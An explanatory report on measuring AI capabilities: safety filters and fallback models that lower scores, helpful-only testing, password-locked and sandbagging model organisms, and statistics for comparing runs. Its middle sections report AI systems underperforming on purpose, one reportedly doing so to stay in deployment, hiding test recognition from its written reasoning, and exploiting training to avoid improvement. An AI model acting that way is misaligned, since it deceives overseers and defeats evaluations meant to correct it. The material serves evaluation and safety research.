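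An evaluator can at least check whether the advice is useful beyond the test. The HAL team holds a private set of CORE-Bench tasks based on other papers. If CORE-Agent's lead over the general harness disappears on those tasks, its designers probably fitted it to the original papers. If the lead persists, that would show that the advice helps with reproducing papers in general, though some of the credit would still belong to the people who wrote the advice.

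## Refusals and safety filters counted as failures

Harness faults hold a model back by accident, and safeguards do it on purpose. A plain pass rate counts both as failures.

A safeguard can give a capable model a low score in three ways. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it always refused to answer. A filter may also block the request or cut off the answer. These filters are often classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous topics. Or the system may send the request to a weaker model, whose answer then counts towards the stronger model's score.

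Refusals, blocks and rerouting each lower f, the share of tasks that the model attempts, in the first section's identity, score = fc + (1 − f)g. The value of g is zero after a refusal or a block. After rerouting, it is the weaker model's success rate on the tasks it receives, so the loss is smaller but easier to miss.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has unusually broad safeguards. Anthropic built it from the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, and added classifiers that flag requests on subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user, while the API blocks it unless the developer has turned on a fallback. On the same task, an evaluator using the API could therefore record a failure while one using an app records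 Opus's answer.

### Fable 5's return in July 2026

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdrew them. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned to service on July 1.

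Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares scores from before and after on the company's own benchmarks:

| Tasks | June (%) | July (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, debugging from a live system's records | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6 | 43.3 |

This is close to a paired comparison. The bottom two rows help check whether Anthropic had weakened the model in general, since scores on those tasks should then have fallen too. Anthropic had announced a new classifier and no change to the model, so the more likely explanation for the lower debugging scores is that the classifier stopped Fable 5 from finishing many of those tasks. Mercor instead wrote that the re-released model "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction".

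Mercor did not report how many tasks were rerouted, but the size of the drop allows a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it scores about the same on the debugging tasks, the fall from 69.7% to 50.3% means that Opus handled nearly four fifths of them (19.4 / 24.4). The share would be smaller if Opus is worse at debugging than at integration, or if switching models partway through a task loses progress.

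Anthropic lists debugging and log analysis among the harmless uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. It accepts that the classifiers will sometimes block them anyway, as part of a "safety margin" that stops many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A block is therefore only weak evidence that a debugging task was dangerous, and it does not indicate that the model was unable to do the task.

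The wording of a task can also affect whether a model completes it. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework project, reported that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a coding task phrased like a security tester's report. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report. Fable 5 scored 90% on the benchmark overall, so the phrasing is a likelier cause than a lack of skill. Rerunning Fable 5 with the same repairs described as ordinary bugs would test this.

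### Bounds on ability when tasks are blocked

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 coding tasks. A filter blocks 30, and the model solves 56 of the other 70. It has solved 56% of all the tasks and 80% of those it answered. Without the filter, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 30 blocked tasks, so its score would have been between 56% and 86%.

Like model A's 90% in the first section, the 80% covers only tasks that the model attempted. If the filter mostly stopped difficult security work, the model might have solved only six of the 30 blocked tasks without it, for a total of 62%. If it mostly stopped easy debugging, the model might have solved 27, for a total of 83%. A customer who relies on the 80% could therefore expect too much, while a risk assessor could underestimate the danger. The model's capability could even exceed 86%, because some of the 14 failures on answered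 tasks may be spurious.

When blocked tasks are counted as failures, the score with nothing blocked lies between the reported score and that score plus the share of tasks blocked. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate this range for two benchmarks. Vals AI, a testing company, let Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 take over whenever Fable 5.1 refused, and also calculated scores with those attempts counted as failures.

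| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 267 | 262 |
| Attempts that used a fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback answers (%) | 85.0 | 22.9 |
| Score with fallbacks as failures (%) | 79.0 | 10.7 |
| Success rate without a fallback (%) | 86.5 | 41.8 |
| Possible score with nothing blocked (%) | 79.0 to 87.6 | 10.7 to 85.1 |

The range is narrow enough to be useful for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but so wide for SRE Bench that the results give almost no information about what Fable 5.1 could do.

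An evaluator can sometimes narrow the range by checking whether the blocked tasks are harder than the rest. On SRE Bench, the fallback models solved 32 of the 195 attempts they took over (16%), while Fable 5.1 solved 42% of the attempts it completed alone. Either the fallback models are weaker or the filter stopped the harder tasks. Running the fallback models on the other 67 attempts would help separate these explanations. If they solved about 16% of those too, the two groups would probably be similar in difficulty, and 42% would be a reasonable guess for Fable 5.1 on the whole benchmark.

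Another company's model can serve the same purpose. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without Opus. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those tasks and 24.0% of the full set, so the tasks that Fable 5 handed over do not seem to have been harder. In that case, 22.8% is a fair estimate of how Fable 5 would have done on the full set, at least if the same tasks are hard for both models.

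### Which model answered

When a weaker model takes over, evaluators can lose the information they need for these calculations. In the example of 100 tasks, suppose the weaker model solves 15 of the 30 it receives. The published score is then 71%, and nobody can tell from that score that the stronger model solved 56 tasks. The same article reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had produced each answer.

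The switch can also come late. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. The same task could therefore pass the filter in one attempt and fail in another, depending on what the model opened or wrote. Repeating each task several times would show how often the outcome varies.

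Anthropic can measure the effect of its safeguards because it can run the same model with and without them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5, the version with safeguards, which fell back to Opus in 20.9% of runs. If those runs had been a random sample and Opus had scored its usual 82.7% on them, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). The 2.6-point shortfall may come from harder tasks in the fallback runs or from problems when Opus took over, but with 445 runs it could also be chance.

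On SWE-bench Verified, the safeguards made almost no difference: Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. They had a much larger effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus answered the questions it refused, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures, which put it in 94th place on Vals AI's ranking. Mythos 5 scored 94.1%. The 55.6% is a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science, and the 93.2% is close to accurate only because Opus also does well on these questions.

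Scores measured with the filters on also go out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August change to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Biology scores from June and September could differ a great deal even if Fable 5 itself had not changed, so evaluators should report the test date and the fallback model.

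### Testing without safeguards

A model can still refuse requests after its safety filters are removed, so developers use a helpful-only model, a version that complies with requests the released model would decline. METR's rule that refusals are spurious failures also keeps refusals from being mistaken for a lack of capability.

Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert exercises and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for tests that the model had no tendency to refuse. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. The helpful-only version still considered refusing or deliberately underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but even a helpful-only model's score can be too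 low for this reason.

OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and fine-tune it, and OpenAI could not count on its refusals surviving. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could do with it, assuming someone with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned one version not to refuse, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

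The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals would not lower its score. They also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

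In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and trailed it on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the benchmarks an existing open-weight model scored close to the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk without substantially advancing what open-weight models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

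Refusals explain part of the improvement in biology. On the questions where the released model had scored zero, the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers needed the version with only its refusals removed to tell how much of a gain came from willingness to answer and how much from new skill.

In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level security puzzles by an amount that could be chance, and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Many of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, used hints poorly or gave up too soon. METR's guidelines count giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so a better harness might have raised these scores. Wallace and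 colleagues acknowledge that their harness was simple and their training data limited.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little risk beyond what was already available. It does not make the estimate of gpt-oss's own abilities more certain, and the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the threshold.

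### The product's risk and the risk if safeguards fail

A helpful-only score is evidence about what could happen if someone steals the model or bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. For an open-weight model, what it can do without safeguards is the main question from the day of release, so a score of zero due to refusals shouldn't be reassuring.

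A deployed product's risk depends on both the model and its safeguards. An ordinary benchmark run with the filters on is a poor measure of that risk, because an attacker will keep trying after the first block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers had kept the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, but nobody had tried to evade the classifiers. A separate bug bounty provided better evidence. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. AISI, however, had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

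Customers need a third kind of score, measured on the product with its filters and fallback on and with nobody trying to get around them. Mercor's 50.3% is a good guide for a programmer who wanted to debug with Fable 5 in July 2026, even though the underlying model could probably have done much better.

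## Models trained to hide a capability

A refusal or a switch to a weaker model usually leaves a trace that an evaluator can find. A model that gave worse answers than it could would leave only a low score, which could also mean that it lacked the ability. If a better prompt doesn't raise the score, either the prompt failed to bring out the ability or the model doesn't have it. METR faced the same uncertainty with o1.

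Researchers test elicitation methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly in most circumstances, and keep a way of switching the ability back on. The score with the ability switched on is what a perfect elicitation method would reach, so they can measure how close other methods come without using the switch. They call such a model a model organism, after the biologists' term for laboratory species such as the fruit fly.

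### A password that unlocks the skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For the coding version, the researchers used 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve. They took strong answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model trained further on GPT-4's solutions, and weak answers from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They then trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model to reproduce the strong answers when the prompt contained the password and the weak answers otherwise.

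The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared before and after the problem. Most of the weak examples had a different sentence there, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model learned to respond to the password rather than to any added sentence. Anyone who tested the trained model without the password would have concluded that it was poor at programming.

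Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked model, without the password, on correct solutions written by GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, including coding and mathematics, training on a single solution at least 256 times was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

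When the researchers locked one model's coding and mathematics abilities behind passwords, fine-tuning it on either subject largely unlocked the other, even when each had its own password.

Demonstrations were not always necessary. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 programs, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this cycle 50 times. This simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, recovered most of the coding ability but required generating and checking 32,000 programs.

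### Where recovery fell short

Training the locked models on poor demonstrations gave poor results, even when there were many demonstrations. Models trained on solutions by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations in which a developer fine-tunes a new model on an older model's work, as Anthropic had done with Claude 3.

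Training on demonstrations also worked only if the locked model could imitate them. In one task, the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. Training on reference explanations never brought it up to the score it got with the password, but training on explanations in the style it had learned to use with the password did.

Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model almost never got anything right. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model that imitated it produced hardly any correct solutions to reward. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at a problem and favour those that beat the average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand and eight attempts per problem, every attempt fails on more than 99% of problems. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck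 and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to exploit this weakness by avoiding good attempts.

Jang and colleagues' coding model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it saw a cue associated with safety testing. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower score in the most firmly locked version, but it did restore a more weakly locked one, so the training itself was working. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from a smaller model restored both within about 100 training steps. A score that stays flat during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless fine-tuning on good demonstrations has also failed.

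### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to elicit a hidden ability. Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, without changing its parameters. The researchers used multiple-choice questions and a code-generation task. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity in chosen situations, in this case when the password was missing.

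On the multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. This may be because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a prompt only has to work briefly, while a program can run to hundreds of tokens and fail because of one faulty section. An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have overestimated how well it works for code. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining techniques works better than using one, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

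The verdict on steering has not held up so well. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different kind of steering and measured how much of the hidden ability came back:

share recovered = (e − l) / (u − l)

Here l is the locked score, u is the score with the password, and e is the score after elicitation. If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, elicitation has recovered three quarters of the gap.

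Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the model's activations in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues' method sets them to a chosen value instead:

h′ = h + (t − h·v)v

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction in which locked and unlocked runs differ on average, and t is the value along v when the model is unlocked. In one small model, the value along v was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked, and performance jumped at about 31. Adding 40 to the locked value raises it only to 12, so the model stays locked, but setting it to 68 unlocks the model. Le and colleagues think this is why the earlier attempts failed, although adding a large enough amount would also unlock the model.

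| Type of lock | Task | Share recovered by the new steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Password, 11 models built by Le and colleagues | Multiple choice | 94 to 101 |
| Password, three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues | Multiple choice | 44 to 99 |
| Password, three models specialised in code | Writing code | 92 to 105 |
| Password, one general model | Writing code | 39 |
| Circuit-broken, rebuilt by Le and colleagues | Multiple choice | −11 |
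| Circuit-broken, released by Hofstätter and colleagues | Multiple choice | 35 |

Fine-tuning did about as well as the new steering on the 11 password-locked models. On the rebuilt circuit-broken model it recovered at most 19%, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to rely on fine-tuning. The tasks differed, though, and the rebuilt lock may have been stronger. Every such result depends on the lock as well as the method, so we can say that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities only for some of the locks tested so far.

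The 35% in the last row depends heavily on how the answers were scored. When Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap in that model. But much of the text the model wrote freely was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent answers. A model in that state could pass a multiple-choice test and still be useless for writing a program.

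The new steering method also needs examples of the model performing without hiding the ability. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked runs were enough, but the researchers had the password needed to produce the unlocked runs. Evaluators would have no such password for a model that hides an ability of its own accord.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

If a model fails a coding task, gets some training and then passes, it may have had the skill all along or it may have learned it from the training. This uncertainty is the main objection to using fine-tuning to measure what a model can already do, and Donoway and colleagues set out to resolve it.

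One reason to think that training reveals a hidden skill rather than teaching a new one is how little training the password experiments needed. A single solved problem isn't enough to teach programming, so if training on one turns a model from a poor programmer into a good one, the model probably had the skill already. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap, which leaves little room to store a new skill.

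But one example can teach a model something simple. From a single worked invoice, an agent could learn that totals are rounded to the nearest five cents, a rule it could not have known otherwise. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this with noughts and crosses in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their models played against a program that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time, because they only had to repeat the winning moves.

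Training a model on examples unrelated to the test avoids teaching it the answers. If training on a mathematics solution, which contains no C++, improves a model's C++, it has probably weakened whatever was holding the model back. Taylor and colleagues found that this test can miss hidden capabilities and can also wrongly suggest them. One of their sandbagging models, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and training on one usually helped with the others. Another, Oak, underperformed only on a set of security puzzles, and training on other tasks did not improve its results on those puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to hide a capability, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one programming example, possibly because it learned a better way to set out its answers.

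Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on the same kind of weak answers the models already gave. Those answers could not teach a new skill, so any improvement must come from the training disturbing the lock. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. This effect was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, so the content of the demonstrations mattered, either because it showed the models what was wanted or because it taught them a new skill.

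If fine-tuning raises a locked model's score only to the level it reaches with the password, the fine-tuning probably just removed the lock. If the score goes well past that level, removing the lock can't explain the whole gain. The password raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35. At most 13 of those points can come from ability that the lock was hiding. The other 22 or so came from new learning or from ability that the password didn't bring out either.

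The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. If a locked model climbs from 20% to 60% and an unskilled one from 20% to 25%, the training itself seems to account for about five points of the locked model's gain, and the lock for most of the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues' set-up contains a rough version of this control. Before Pythia-1B supplied the weak answers, it was trained on the strong model's solutions to about 380 problems, and it was still a poor programmer. The locked DeepSeek model often needed only one solution to recover the skill. But Pythia is a much smaller model, and a small model may learn less from any training. A better control would match the locked model in size and training history, except for the skill in question.

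Such a control is hard to find outside a toy experiment, because a model that seems unskilled may also have untapped ability. Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked one team to identify the sandbaggers among five models that another team had prepared. Training on one demonstration per task fully restored the sandbaggers' performance where the team tried it, and in a check after the game it also restored Oak's. But some of the honest models improved too, one of them by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. The team classified only two of the five models correctly. It probably made the problem worse by keeping whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, because picking the best of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if the training does nothing.

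These false alarms matter less to a risk assessor than they did in the game. The assessor wants to know what the model can do with a little help, and an honest model that gains 10 points from one demonstration was also underperforming, whatever the reason. Whether the demonstration revealed a capability or taught it matters more when someone wants to accuse a model of hiding something or to estimate how much work an attacker would need to do.

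### When failed elicitation is reassuring

Clymer's Redwood Research essay on bounding risk sets out three conditions that must hold before an evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees no dangerous ability can conclude that the model has none. The evaluator trains the model on one set of tasks and tests it on another. First, a model that would underperform in the test must also underperform in training, since training cannot remove behaviour that never occurs. Second, training must penalise underperformance. Third, the model must respond to that penalty by no longer underperforming.

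The requirement that the model also underperform in training can fail by chance. Suppose an evaluator has ten tasks and puts five, chosen at random, in the training set. If the model underperforms on just one task, there is a one in two chance that the task ends up in the test set. If it underperforms on three, the chance that all three end up there is one in 12. Oak shows that training on the wrong tasks may then not help at all.

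More tasks would reduce this risk, but the model might still behave differently in training than in the test. Language models can sometimes distinguish their own writing from someone else's. During fine-tuning, a model predicts the next word of a demonstration that another author wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own text. A model that detected this difference could imitate the demonstrations and still underperform in the test. Clymer suggests mixing human and model writing within a demonstration so that the model can't distinguish which it is continuing.

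Training penalizes underperformance only if the demonstrations or the grading are good enough. Training a model to copy Llama-7B's solutions, for example, did not push it to program better than Llama-7B. Human demonstrations and grading have the same limit when a model is better than people, or good in a different way. Clymer gives the example of agents that checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Training such an agent to work like a person might make it worse. For now, human effort can partly make up for this, since an expert can spend a week demonstrating something an agent does in five minutes.

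Even with a good signal, training may not remove the behaviour. Jang and colleagues' reward favoured correct code, for example, but their models never wrote enough of it to learn. Clymer thinks evaluators could often deal with this by suggesting a specific approach and checking that the model tries it. Rare underperformance is harder to train away, because a model that underperforms on one task in a thousand loses almost no reward.

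Clymer is fairly optimistic about supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from demonstrations. "Do not hold back" is a simple lesson, much like "do not refuse", which models learn from few examples. The password experiments support this. Ordinary training is also likely to correct a model that holds back on many tasks, as with Cedar. If a model holds back on only a few tasks, the dip in its scores may look odd, but people can only notice the dip if they know how well the model should have done, and nobody knows that for an unfamiliar kind of task.

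### How artificial locks differ from real sandbagging

A model that sandbags to look harmless could work quite differently from a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why their locks may be easier to remove than real sandbagging. A locked model follows a simple rule about one password, while a real sandbagger's behavior might depend on its whole situation. The researchers also trained the hidden skill directly into the model, which may have made it easier to recover.

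They tested part of this worry with small networks that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Some networks learned the task before the lock, and others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. If a real model learned to hold back early in training, the single-demonstration results could therefore be too optimistic.

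Reasoning could make a model that sandbags deliberately either easier or harder to counter. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate weaker ones more or less by reflex, so there was no plan to read. A model that had to work out when to hold back might reveal that in its written reasoning. But it might also notice an elicitation attempt and adapt to it, which a model acting by reflex cannot do.

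Le and colleagues offer some evidence that the cause of a model's underperformance affects how to reverse it. Their steering method worked on models prompted to answer wrongly, models with a trained-in password, and models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, but each kind needed a different steering direction. A direction taken from the prompted models recovered almost nothing in the password-locked ones. So an evaluator could not find a direction using an artificial sandbagger and expect it to work on a real one.

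Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that many existing locks are too weak to be informative. If a few rounds of prompting can recover the hidden skill, we learn little about how the same prompts would work on a more capable model. If the locking has damaged the skill, we learn nothing from a failed attempt to recover it. Their own model looks for security flaws in code and withholds the ones that a weaker reviewer would miss. They check that it still has the skill by looking for the right answer in its private reasoning. The model resisted the prompting methods they tried and, to a lesser extent, further training.

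Stronger locks make the test harder, but Clymer describes a limit that applies to all locks. Researchers can only check whether a method recovers an ability they have already seen, because they can't build a locked model to practise on for an ability that nobody knows how to bring out.

### Test awareness in deployed models

A model that sandbags only when it matters has to recognise that it is being tested. There is now good evidence that leading models often do. According to the online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined Claude Mythos's internal activity found that it recognised tests and changed its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. This awareness seems hard for developers to remove. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an experiment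 in which researchers left out every example mentioning tests from the early training data. The model still mentioned tests more often as training went on.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that when models detect an evaluation, they sometimes try harder to pass it and sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. On a coding benchmark, recognising the test could raise a model's score as easily as lower it.

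There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance. When Clymer wrote, language models seemed barely able to reason their way to sandbagging, but this is no longer true of the strongest ones. The same essay on evaluation awareness reports that Meta's Muse Spark, in Apollo's tests, named the organisations testing it and underperformed to stay in deployment. Jang and colleagues found that other leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about how the training worked. They did so more often when they had picked up that knowledge from their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. A lack of inclination to act on such plans, rather than an inability to form them, was mainly what kept the models from sandbagging.

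## How evaluators attribute a difference to one cause

When a score falls after a change of prompt, harness or model, the cause may be the change or chance. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and that people should interpret them as carefully as laboratory results. She gives the example of a treatment that seems to suppress the production of a protein, because a test shows less of the protein in treated cells than in untreated ones. The test measures only the amount, so it doesn't show whether the cells are making less of the protein or breaking it down faster.

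A pass rate is the same kind of evidence. It measures how many tasks a model completed under certain conditions, and any reason given for a low rate is an inference. Batalis also warns against inferring one ability from another. A model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol may be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. She is not criticizing evaluations, since a few more experiments could show whether the cells were making less protein or destroying more. Evaluators can similarly run more tests to find out why a pass rate dropped.

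### Designing the comparison

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to run the full test suite after every edit. The agent had been solving 160 of 200 tasks, and with the new instruction it solves 140. The company wants to know whether the instruction caused the drop.

The evaluator has to state the factor precisely, because "the prompt" covers too much. An instruction to run tests changes what the agent does, but it also lengthens the prompt and makes the agent spend tokens on running the tests. Everything else should stay the same, including conditions that are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. An evaluator who ran the baseline in June and the new prompt in July, on different machines, could mistake a gap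 like that for the effect of the instruction. Alternating the two conditions over the same few days avoids this and also protects against a provider changing how it serves the model.

What to hold constant depends partly on the question. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends identical scoring in every comparison but allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to measure capability. In that case the evaluator should put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each model. The comparison would be unfair if one model got twenty attempts at a good prompt and another got only one.

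The design also needs controls. The baseline partly serves as a capability control, since the agent can evidently do most of the tasks it solved there. The evaluator might also check that the agent can run the test suite by asking it to do only that, just as Liang and colleagues checked that a model could program each rule by stating the rule in words. A do-nothing control, which reruns the baseline unchanged, shows how much the score varies from run to run. A variant adds a harmless instruction of the same length. If that also lowers the score, the cause may be the extra text rather than the test suite.

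Repeated runs are necessary because a model's answers vary. According to NAAIMES, they vary even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because doing so can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly from question to question, between one third and 1. The model's average score would be 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

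If the company has been rewording the instruction while watching the scores, it needs held-out tasks for the final comparison. NAAIMES suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, that leaves about 50 for the final evaluation, which makes the margin of error about twice as wide as with all 200. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. With a small benchmark, it would be better to tune on fewer tasks.

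Transcripts can suggest why the score fell. The evaluator should read successful and failed runs from both conditions, preferably without knowing which condition each came from. Language models can help sort the transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency, found that they did this best when given concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. In the company's case, the transcripts might show that most of the new failures ended at the token limit. That would make the limit a plausible cause, but agents also run out of tokens on tasks they would have failed anyway, so the evaluator needs to test the explanation separately.

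### When the effect depends on something else

The obvious test is to raise the token limit and run both prompts again. The results might look like this:

| Token limit | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Doubled | 82 | 81 | −1 |

The instruction hurts performance mostly when the token limit is low. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is the difference between the instruction's effects at the two limits, here 9 points. An evaluator who tested the instruction only at the doubled limit would have reported that it was harmless.

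A factor's effect can also depend on the model. OpenCode, for example, trailed other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B but not with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If a factor adds 10 points to one model's score and takes 10 from another's, the average effect is zero, and a report that gives only the average would leave out both effects. Evaluators should therefore test more than one model before making a general claim. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they come from the same developer or learned from similar data.

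Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because they combine the uncertainty of two changes. If each change in the table has a margin of ±6 points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a margin of about ±8.5 points, so the measured interaction of 9 points is only just distinguishable from zero.

People often find that a factor has a significant effect on one model but not on another, and conclude that the models respond to it differently, without calculating the margin of error on the difference between the two effects. Suppose the factor raises one model's score by 7 points and the other's by 5, each with a margin of ±6. Only the first gain is significant, but the gains differ by just 2 points, with a margin of ±8.5, so there is no good evidence that the models respond differently.

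### The same 200 tasks under two prompts

The totals of 160 and 140 leave out how the individual tasks fared:

| | Passes with the instruction | Fails with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at baseline | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Fails at baseline | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Thirty tasks pass only at baseline and ten pass only with the instruction, a net loss of 20 tasks, or 10 points. The standard error, a measure of how far such a difference typically strays by chance, is:

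SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b is 30, c is 10 and n is 200, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so the true drop probably lies between 4 and 16 points.

An evaluator who had only the two pass rates would have to treat them as if they came from separate sets of tasks:

SE = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200)

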